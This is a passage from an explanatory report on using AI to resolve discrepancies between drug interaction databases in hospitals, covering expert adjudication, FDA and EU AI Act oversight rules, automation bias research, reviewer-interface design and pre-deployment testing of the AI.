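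Using the workgroup's instrument, DRIVE (DRug Interaction eVidence Evaluation), assessors decide whether the evidence is sufficient to conclude that an interaction exists, and judge its clinical importance separately. This separation helps with discrepancies because two databases can both report that dabigatran levels change but differ on whether the change matters.

Judging whether a study is relevant takes more detail. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* used published literature and interviews to list 56 things experts want to know before making a recommendation. Many concern study design. Results from healthy volunteers may not apply to patients with the symptoms the drug treats, and a study that used larger doses than doctors normally prescribe may have little bearing on ordinary treatment.

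In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) examined how to decide which interactions deserve an alert. They reviewed the literature and consulted a panel that included database publishers and health record vendors. The panel considered five criteria most important: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and the supporting evidence. A database's severity rating covers only the first of these.

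The doctor also needs practical instructions. *Quality Indicators of Pharmaceutical Care for Integrative Healthcare* summarises work by Floor-Schreudering and colleagues, who used the Delphi technique, in which a panel votes in several rounds. The 23 panellists, who included pharmacists and physicians, agreed on 15 elements for a guideline on managing an interaction. An instruction such as "Monitor for bleeding" omits several that are easy to forget, including when to start managing the interaction, how to monitor the patient and when to stop.

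*The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions* describes a similar method for interactions between a drug and a disease. In its six-step plan, a multidisciplinary panel defines the disease, selects the drugs, and gathers evidence from product information, guidelines, handbooks and studies. The plan addresses the problem that product information sometimes warns against a drug without enough accessible evidence. An adjudicator can have the same problem with a label, so the label alone shouldn't settle the discussion.

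These methods rest largely on expert agreement about what to consider. That makes them sensible checklists, but it doesn't prove that two experts using the same checklist will reach the same answer, or the right one.

### An adjudication procedure

A hospital could combine these methods with independent review as follows.

1. **Write the question.** The knowledge base owner states the drugs, the patients and the decision at stake, and attaches the exact passages from both sources.
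2. **Judge separately.** Two experts each write down an answer, the evidence for it and the patients it covers. Neither sees the other's work. At least one should know the clinical setting, so a question about antidotes needs an emergency physician.
3. **Compare.** If the experts agree on the action and on the patients it covers, the decision stands. If they chose the same action for incompatible reasons, they discuss it, because one of the reasons may be wrong.
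4. **Settle differences.** A third expert reads both arguments. This person may choose either answer, write a different one, or conclude that the evidence is insufficient and set a temporary policy.
5. **Record and publish.** The owner enters the decision with its evidence, reason, scope and expiry date, and an adjudicator checks the entry.

The separation in the second step does most of the work. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each expert is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and a third expert breaks ties, the final answer is wrong with probability:

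3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 2.8%

Real experts read the same papers, so their errors overlap. If half of each expert's errors come from cases that mislead all three, the final error rate is about 5.8%. If the second expert copies the first, the rate stays at 10%.

Researchers already use two independent reviewers and an adjudicator to score AI systems. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), two pharmacists independently scored AI models' answers on a set of prescriptions with 270 known problems. They agreed on 97% of the items (kappa 0.938) and discussed the eight on which they differed. A senior researcher settled any disagreements that remained.

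A hospital shouldn't expect a kappa that high, because the pharmacists in Beijing were comparing answers with an official key, whereas adjudicators of a reference discrepancy have to work out the answer themselves. Nearly perfect agreement on difficult questions might mean that the two reviewers had talked beforehand.

### One discrepancy from flag to record

Micromedex lists flumazenil as contraindicated with alprazolam, but WebMD lists no interaction. The following hypothetical example shows how a hospital might resolve this discrepancy using the evidence in Pfizer's flumazenil label.

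The owner writes the question: "Should our emergency doctors withhold flumazenil from an adult because the patient has taken too much alprazolam?" A drug information pharmacist and an emergency physician answer separately. The pharmacist wants to keep the contraindication because flumazenil can cause seizures in people who are dependent on benzodiazepines, and a doctor often can't find out at night whether a patient is. The physician wants to remove it because the label lists benzodiazepine overdose as an approved use.

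The two experts accept the same evidence but disagree about patients with an unknown history. The owner could have missed this if the form had asked only for a severity rating. A toxicologist, as the third expert, writes advice that differs from the advice in both databases, and the owner creates the record.

*A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, from a World Wide Web Consortium task force, is a good starting template for an adjudication record. Its ten items include the drugs, the possible harm, the recommended action, the modifying factors and the evidence. An adjudication record also needs the reason for the decision, any dissent, the scope and an expiry date.

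| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drugs and setting | Flumazenil for an adult with a suspected alprazolam overdose, in the emergency department |
| Discrepancy | Micromedex: contraindicated. WebMD: no interaction listed. Both checked in April 2025 |
| Possible harm | Seizures if the patient receives flumazenil; continued sedation if the doctor withholds it |
| Modifying factors | Long-term benzodiazepine use, a seizure disorder, cyclic antidepressants |
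| Evidence | Product label. Consciousness improved in 80% of 148 treated patients with a confirmed benzodiazepine overdose. Six of 446 treated patients had seizures, and four of those six had also taken a large dose of cyclic antidepressants |
| How often it arises | Not yet counted at this hospital |
| Decision | Don't withhold flumazenil because of alprazolam alone. Check the modifying factors first, continue supportive care, and watch for renewed sedation |
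| Reason | The label approves this use, and the main danger depends on the patient |
| Dissent | The pharmacist would withhold flumazenil if nobody knows the patient's history |
| Scope | Alprazolam only. Other benzodiazepines need their own entry |
| Decided by | Three names, with roles and the date |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the label or either database changes |

The next reviewers can start from the dissent. If a new study measures seizures in patients with an unknown history, they can see at once that it is relevant to the point on which the experts disagreed.

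The owner should start a new review some weeks before the advice expires and leave the old advice visible, marked with its date, until a new decision replaces it. If the software deleted the advice on its last day, a doctor that night would see Micromedex's contraindication again with no explanation.

### What FDA expects in the United States

American law treats some medical software as a device, which brings it under FDA's control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, explains which decision support falls outside that category. To do so, software has to meet four criteria:

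- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, a group that includes pharmacists and nurses.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

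The criteria come from a 2016 law. The guidance gives FDA's reading of them and isn't itself binding.

A discrepancy system can meet the first two criteria fairly easily. Software that reads a QT interval from a doctor's report is using medical information, but it would fail the first criterion if it measured the interval on the tracing itself.

The third criterion is harder to meet for a system that proposes resolutions. FDA accepts a list of options, which may be in order of priority, but not a specific directive that replaces the professional's judgement. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it and otherwise meets the criteria. A developer would struggle to rely on that exception before adjudication, because a reference discrepancy usually means that two respected sources favour different options.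 Showing both options, with the AI's preferred one first, fits the guidance better than showing a single answer.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relied on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should show the user its sources, with their date or version, and which patient data are missing. Interaction alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source. FDA also warns against overloading the user, so the software should put the most relevant information first and keep the rest available.

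A doctor who sees the hospital's advice on flumazenil can open the adjudication record and check much of the basis for it, including the evidence, the reason and the date. FDA's examples of accepted sources include reference information from accredited medical institutions, so a well-documented local decision may qualify.

FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The table gives a likely interpretation of some cases, but a developer would need FDA's view to be sure.

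| What the software does | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Shows a pharmacist both entries on atorvastatin and dabigatran | Not a device. FDA lists interaction notifications among its examples |
| Gives the pharmacist one proposed answer on the same pair | Uncertain. More than one option may be appropriate |
| Warns a nurse that apixaban is missing from the hospital's list, an hour before the dose | Uncertain. FDA lists medication reconciliation among its examples, but the decision may count as time-critical |
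| Recommends for or against flumazenil during an overdose | Probably a device, because the decision is urgent |
| Sends advice to the patient | A device. The exclusion covers only software for professionals |

The guidance is written for developers and puts no direct duty on the reviewer. Under it, whether software counts as a device depends on what the software is for and what it lets a professional check. Software doesn't become a device because a pharmacist approves every proposal unread, so a hospital can't treat a product's status as proof that staff are reviewing the proposals. The status also doesn't determine who is liable if a patient is harmed.

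### What European law and CIOMS expect

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and sets its main oversight duties for the high-risk ones. CIOMS gives AI-based medical software as an example of a high-risk system, but says that tools used in drug safety work will probably have to be classified case by case. A tool that advises on individual patients is more likely to count as high-risk than one that only helps editors compare reference texts.

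Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

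Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, here the hospital, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The hospital wouldn't meet this duty by assigning a junior pharmacist who isn't allowed to overrule the system, even if she read each case carefully.

These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, a group that included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act. A hospital that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it should ask the developer how the system will meet Article 14.

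In the United States, letting the professional check the basis of a recommendation can help keep software out of device regulation, whereas in the EU a regulated high-risk system must provide for effective oversight.

The CIOMS guidance is not legally binding, and it covers the processing of side-effect reports, which is similar to handling reference discrepancies but very different from making decisions at the bedside. Its advice on reviewers is more practical than that in either legal text. CIOMS advises that staff should feel able to challenge the AI and should be trained in the areas where its output is known to need checking. It also warns that experts may reject a correct answer because it was unexpected. Before the system goes into use, a drug safety expert typically becomes accountable for its results and for adapting work processes to it.

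### When the reviewer takes the blame without having control

All these rules assume that a person can prevent the AI's mistakes. Critics object that the person may have no real chance to do so, yet still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology.

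The Shanghai prescription system shows how a reviewer could be blamed for a decision they did not control. Its online pharmacists had 30 seconds to respond, and doctors could overrule them by giving a reason. A pharmacist whose name appeared on an overruled prescription would have had little time to judge it and no power to stop it, though there is no report that anyone blamed a pharmacist for the outcome.

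Huang and colleagues argue that pharmacists should verify the AI's output, catch what it overlooks, and be ultimately accountable for medication safety. The best of their five models found 190 of the 270 problems in 100 prescriptions from a competition. A pharmacist who checked only the flagged problems would be accountable for the 80 it missed without having seen them. To find them, she would have to review every prescription in full, and the AI would save her little time. The models were public web versions, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, so newer models may miss fewer problems. However, as misses became rarer, each one would be harder for a person to spot.

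Defenders of human review reply that the errors would still occur without the pharmacist, who might catch a few of them and can explain the decision to the patient. This is a good argument for having a reviewer, provided she catches some errors, but it doesn't justify blaming her for the errors she misses.

Another reply is to give reviewers control that matches their responsibility, as Articles 14 and 26 attempt to do. That can work for adjudicators, who have days to read the evidence and can reject both sources. It works much less well for a pharmacist with 30 seconds per case, because the authority to overrule the AI is of little use without time to check whether it is wrong. Cost pressure makes this worse. CIOMS cautions on its page for *Working Group XIV*, which wrote the report, that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add.

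Hospitals can also divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. The developer would answer for a discrepancy that the software should have detected, the knowledge base owner for a wrong entry, and the committee for a deadline that made proper review impossible. The reviewer would answer only for her judgement of what she saw. CIOMS's practice of naming an accountable person for each phase lends some support to this approach. But a hospital's internal arrangement doesn't bind a court or a licensing board, either of which may still look first at the person who signed.

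A detailed log helps with that, but it can also be used against the reviewer. A record of what was on her screen, how long she had and whether she could stop the prescription can prove that she had no real choice. But she will look careless if the log shows only that she could easily have opened the evidence. The log should therefore include her workload and deadline as well as the documents she could have opened.

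Before the system goes live, the committee can ask, for each of the six roles, which errors that person could notice and what they could do about them. If a pharmacist has neither the time nor the authority to change a decision, the hospital should give her both or take her name off the approval. If it removes her name, it would have to call the decision automatic, and the committee would have to answer for it.

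## Presenting a case so that the reviewer judges it independently

A pharmacist with enough time and the authority to overrule the AI may still accept a wrong answer because the screen showed it first. Accepting it is a commission error, one form of automation bias. The other form, an omission error, is missing a problem the software didn't flag, such as a dose limit that appears in only one of two database entries.

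### How often people follow wrong advice

An older experiment measured both errors in prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases and flagged the dangerous drug in another three. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

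| Software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a great deal, but students with faulty alert software missed dangerous drugs more often than students without alert software. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was easy to open from the alert. Harder cases and interruptions made no measurable difference.

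The omission figure may be somewhat inflated, because every case with a missed danger also had a false alert. A student who removed the flagged drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, so experienced pharmacists might do better.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would buy a product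 that was wrong in 30% of cases, so these figures show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often it would mislead them in practice.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

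The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with altered advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect was probably larger on the three cases with altered advice, since the other three had no added errors in either group. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors because they didn't consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

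Wrong advice can also change treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI wholesale. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. But doctors could follow bad advice on a few patients without making their notes look different overall.

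### Judging before or after the AI

Asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's proposal is one way to protect the reviewer's independence, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments with opposite results. Yin and colleagues found that physicians engaged more deeply with advice and diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first diagnosis than when they saw it from the start. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists performed better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds afterwards, and they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong.

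*From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT designed to collaborate with clinicians. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who used it as a first opinion scored 9.9 points higher and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the first-opinion and second-opinion groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.22).

These results depend on how often the AI is right. If its advice is usually right, people who follow it more closely will score better on average, and seeing it first looks like an advantage. Nobody has shown that AI advice is usually right about contradictions between drug references. A team that hasn't tested its own AI against expert decisions therefore has good reason to ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's advice.

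AI can still influence people after they write down a first answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made a diagnosis before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so asking reviewers how much the AI influenced them won't show whether it helped.

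Comparing the two answers is more informative. Let *a* be the share of first judgements that are right. Let *h* be the share of those right answers that reviewers abandon after seeing the proposal, and *g* the share of wrong answers that they correct. Showing the proposal improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*)*g* > *ah*

If reviewers start out right 80% of the time, *g* has to be more than four times *h* for their accuracy to improve. If they correct 30% of their wrong answers (*g*) but abandon 10% of their right ones (*h*), accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though *g* is three times *h*.

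The reviewer can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's view can make a model's advice better or worse. One prompt in the study instructs the model to invite the clinician to share an assessment before the analysis begins. If a pharmacist does so, the AI's agreement is no longer a separate opinion. The software should generate and store its proposal before the pharmacist types anything, and keep her assessment out of the prompt.

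### Source passages or a summary

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, which is a reason to show both source passages on the screen. A link alone may not be enough, since Lyell's students had one and still followed most of the false alerts. Lyell and colleagues also cite studies in which people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed. The reviewer should therefore see the passages before any answer, while still forming a view.

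A summary is quicker to read, but it can omit the condition that decides the case. If a summary of flumazenil's label left out the words "to control a life-threatening condition", it would rule out the drug for everyone who had received a benzodiazepine, including the overdose patients the drug is meant to treat.

Showing passages poses the same risk to a lesser degree, because the software selects them. If an exception appears two paragraphs below the selected text, the reviewer may never see it. It is safer to show each full entry with the relevant passage highlighted and ask the reviewer whether anything outside the highlighting changes the answer.

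*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that shows conflicts between guidelines on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). Its registry lists four known conflicts, including one over graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity. When a question matches one of the four, the software checks whether the retrieved passages take different positions. If they do, it prompts the language model to state both positions and name their sources. In Chen's example, a side panel shows passages from two guidelines next to each other.

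Chen asked the system whether graded exercise was still recommended. The system answered that major guidelines no longer recommend it, citing NICE, the British guideline body. It then flagged a conflicting report from the German institute IQWiG, which found low-certainty evidence of short-term benefit in some patients. A doctor reading this response sees an answer before learning that the sources disagree. An adjudicator needs to see the source passages and the conflict before any answer.

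The registry makes the notices predictable because the language model doesn't have to spot contradictions itself. An editor can update the registry as guidelines change, but a conflict that nobody has entered won't trigger a notice. ARCagent also ranks conflicting passages lower when a question doesn't match one of its trigger phrases. This spares doctors irrelevant notices, but a doctor who words a question unexpectedly may see only one side of a conflict.

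Chen tested the answers but not whether clinicians made better decisions with them. An AI judge gave ARCagent 95.3% and Grok-4.20, the model ARCagent is built on, 91.1%. Three medical graduate students rated Grok alone slightly higher, at 94.1% against 93.6%. Parts of ARCagent's layout are worth copying, but its scores are not evidence that side-by-side passages improve judgement.

### Showing the AI's confidence

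A confidence display might help reviewers tell good AI advice from bad. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 30 American pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with a reference picture. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half saw only whether the AI had classed the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line as matching. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's probabilities. The AI normally identified more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

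| Share of correct decisions | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correctly rejected a wrong pill | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI correctly accepted the right pill | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly accepted a wrong pill | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI wrongly rejected the right pill | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists against the most dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong pill on the AI's advice. The evidence for this is very weak because each pharmacist saw only two such cases. With 30 decisions per group, the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions versus 23. The figures for wrongly rejected pills are more reliable because they are based on 240 decisions per group.

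The chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general, which helped with wrong pills but also led them to reject more correct ones that the AI had accepted. Overall, pharmacists were right 94.2% of the time without the chart and 93.1% with it. Those who saw the chart decided 5% to 25% faster, depending on the type of case, but they were about seven years younger on average, which may explain part of the difference.

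A larger trial found a clearer benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating supplied by three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

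The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Its approach suits a review system because the rating doesn't come from the model that gave the advice. But errors that researchers insert on purpose may be easier to catch than an omission in a drug label that all three models learned from. Advice based on such a label could still get a green light.

A hospital should show the AI's confidence rating only after checking such ratings against past adjudications, and only once the reviewing pharmacist has recorded a first judgement. Until then, a plain statement such as "neither source cites a study in patients" is more informative than "82% confident", and she can check it.

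### Explanations don't reliably correct wrong advice

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it may not expose a bad answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues, whom Lester and colleagues cite, likewise found that explanations may add to overreliance.

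This is likely because a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A pharmacist in a hurry might take a specific detail as a sign of accuracy even if it has no citation, like the 14-day rule in the antidote study. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same concern about fluent text but notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

Explanations may work better without a recommendation. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which one group saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding, a second saw both after deciding, and a third saw only an explanation before deciding. Decisions improved in all three groups, but only the third group also learned from the task. For a drug discrepancy, this supports showing the pharmacist the evidence behind each entry and leaving the conclusion to them, at least at first.

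### Asking for a reason either way

Alert systems often make agreeing easier than disagreeing. In Lyell's experiment, students could accept an alert by removing the drug, but had to give a reason to keep it. Doctors at the Belgian hospital must also give a reason to override its most serious alerts. Requiring a reason discourages careless overrides, but it makes a wrong alert easier to accept than to override.

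The experiment had no version that required a reason for accepting, so it can't show how much of the 64.3% came from this imbalance. A discrepancy system can avoid the imbalance by asking for a reason in both cases. A useful reason identifies the passage that settled the question, such as the label's section on approved uses, so "Agree with AI" shouldn't count as a reason.

It is unclear whether requiring a written reason makes reviewers think harder, and some will paste the same sentence every time. But the adjudication record needs a reason anyway, so the requirement adds little work.

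### One case on the screen

Methylene blue is an antidote for a condition in which the blood can't carry enough oxygen. It can cause serotonin syndrome in people who take certain antidepressants, including sertraline. In this hypothetical case, Source A lists taking the two drugs together as contraindicated, and Source B lists it as a serious interaction. A pharmacist has to write advice for the emergency department before a patient needs it.

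The screen opens with a question about treatment: "May our doctors give methylene blue to an adult who takes sertraline?" Asking the reviewer to choose between "contraindicated" and "serious" would produce a label without establishing what a doctor should do.

| Stage | What the pharmacist sees | What stays hidden | What the software records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The question and both full entries side by side, with dates, highlighted passages and links to the cited studies | The AI's proposal, summary and confidence; the second reviewer's answer | The editions shown and which source was on the left |
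| Judge | A form that asks what doctors should do, for which patients, which passage decided it, and whether anything outside the highlighting matters. "Not enough evidence" is an option | The same | Her answer, reason and time taken, which she can't edit later |
| Compare | The AI's proposal and the passages it relies on, beside her own answer | The second reviewer's answer | The exact proposal and the model version |
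| Decide | A choice to keep her answer, change it or refer the case | The second reviewer's answer, until both have finished | Her final answer and a reason, whether or not she agrees with the AI |

Suppose the reviewer first answers that the patient should get another treatment if one would work. If none would and the patient's life is at risk, she would give methylene blue, stop the sertraline and watch for serotonin syndrome. The AI then proposes "contraindicated" because Source A is stricter. She keeps her answer and notes that neither entry covers a patient with no alternative. If the AI had instead quoted a warning she missed, she could have changed her answer, and the record would show what persuaded her. If "contraindicated" had been at the top of the screen from the start, she might have spent her time looking for evidence to support it.

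The second reviewer goes through the same stages separately. When the hospital checks whether the two agree, it should compare their first judgements, made before they saw the proposal. A wrong proposal could mislead both reviewers, and their matching final answers would then look like independent confirmation.

### What an independent first judgement costs

Participants in *Who Goes First?* took no longer when they had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. That may not hold for drug references, because a radiologist has to look at the image either way, while a pharmacist who sees a good AI proposal first might skip much of the reading.

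Suppose that showing reviewers a proposal cuts each review from 20 minutes to five. For the 43 high-priority drug pairs from the multiple sclerosis study, with two reviewers each, requiring an unaided first judgement would add 15 minutes to each of 86 reviews, or about 21.5 hours in total. A hospital can probably spare that time for advice that it will reuse for many patients. It can't ask the same of an online pharmacist with 30 seconds per prescription, or make an emergency doctor complete a form before seeing the advice on flumazenil. A team with a long queue could hide the proposal only in cases where a wrong answer could do serious harm and in a random sample of the rest.

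Reviewers may also dislike judging first. The radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, perhaps because they had already done the work. Kim and colleagues measured a related reaction, trust, in 50 pharmacists who checked pills with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In one arrangement the pharmacists saw the AI's output from the start, and in another they saw it only if it disagreed with their decision. After each check, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

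When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, trust fell by 18.1 points, compared with 16.0 when the same kind of error was visible from the start. Overall, a wrong answer lowered trust by 15.8 points on average and a right one raised it by 3.0, so it would take about five right answers to make up for one wrong one. Some loss of trust is reasonable when a system is wrong a fifth of the time. The paper analyses only the trust ratings, not the pharmacists' decisions.

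A pharmacist who resents the extra step can enter a token answer just to unlock the proposal. The team would be able to see this from the recorded times, because four seconds is too short to read two database entries. They can then ask her whether the form is too long or the deadline too short. If the recorded answers show that, for some type of case, reviewers almost never change a right judgement to a wrong one after seeing the proposal, the team can drop the step for those cases.

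## Testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards

Records of how pharmacists respond to the AI only build up once the system is in use, when a fault can already reach patients. A hospital can find many faults before then by testing the system in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local test set | The AI works through past cases that experts have judged separately | Missed discrepancies, false flags and bad proposals |
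| Repeats and rewording | The AI gets the same cases again, some in different words | Unstable answers |
| Silent running | The system processes live data, but staff don't see its output | Data faults and the number of flags to expect |
| Limited release | A few pharmacists use it for a narrow group of drugs | Delays, and effects on their decisions |

Only the last stage can affect patients. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposed framework for medical AI, recommends that a team set its acceptance criteria before each transition, name the people responsible and prepare a way to roll back. A team that sets the criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the system has already met.

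### The local test set

Published accuracy figures don't show how well the AI will work with a particular hospital's databases and record system. The test set should therefore contain a random sample of the hospital's own comparisons, including many where the sources agree. The team can add rare but dangerous cases, such as flumazenil with alprazolam, but should report the results for these separately so that they don't inflate the positive predictive value.

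The test set should also include awkward data. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital alert systems. Some caused false alerts, and others kept needed alerts from appearing. A common cause was a list of routes that included forms of a drug that don't act on the whole body, so an eye drop, for example, might trigger a warning meant for a tablet.

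Two experts judge each case without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. They should also grade the harm that each wrong answer could cause, because an accuracy figure counts trivial and dangerous errors equally.

### What rewording the questions revealed

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) combined rewording with a grading of harm. The study tested open language models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients' breast cancer records. The models had to find facts in one patient's record, which a system needs to do before it can compare two records, but they didn't look for discrepancies.

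The researchers worded each question in two ways. For example, they asked whether the patient had received treatment before surgery and whether the patient was a recipient of treatment before surgery. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in their first wording and gave the same answer to both wordings 97.3% of the time.

An automatic grader marked 78 answers to the first wording as wrong. An oncologist then reviewed them without seeing the reference answers, and judged 15 to be correct and 15 to be harmless errors. The other 48, or 2.9% of all the answers, could have influenced diagnosis or treatment. This may be an undercount, because the oncologist reviewed only answers that the grader had marked wrong.

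For 38 questions, the grader accepted the answer to one wording but not the other. The oncologist cleared three of these pairs. In 16 of the remaining 35, one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error. The researchers had set the models to give identical output for identical input, so randomness can't explain the differences.

Rewording a prompt reveals answers that depend on the wording, but it would have missed most of the errors in this study. The published accuracy and consistency figures imply that about 60 of the 78 answers marked wrong stayed the same in the second wording, so a team that took consistency as a sign of correctness would have trusted them.

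Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors. But the prompts listed the possible answers, which may have made the models more consistent than open questions would. Results also varied greatly by question. Accuracy on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the models, so a team should report results for each kind of discrepancy as well as the average.

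For drug references, the team can swap the order of the two sources or replace a brand name with the active ingredient. It can also reverse the question and check for contradictory answers, such as yes to both "May our doctors give flumazenil?" and "Should our doctors withhold flumazenil?"

If the model's output varies from run to run, the team should also rerun each case unchanged. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and a 90% chance in 22 runs.

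### When the experts disagree

All these scores depend on a reference answer, which may be wrong. In the Finnish study, one oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer to 87.4% of them. The researchers dropped the other 242. This made the reference answers more reliable, but the dropped questions were probably harder. If Llama-3.1-70B had been right on only half of them, its overall accuracy would have been 89.6%.

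Errors in the reference can make a good AI look bad. Take a test in which every case has two possible answers, the AI is right on 95% of cases and the experts are right on 90%. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The AI appears to be wrong in 14% of cases when scored against the experts' answers, although it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If the AI learned from the same textbooks as the experts, it can instead appear more accurate than it is. An AI that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100% while being right in 90% of cases.

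A third expert can settle some disputes, but not those where the evidence needed to decide doesn't exist. The team should keep disputed cases in the set, label them, and report results with and without them. It can also compare how often the AI agrees with each expert to how often the experts agree with each other. If two pharmacists agree on 85% of cases and the AI agrees with either of them on 84%, that doesn't show that the AI is worse than another pharmacist.

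### Silent running and limited release

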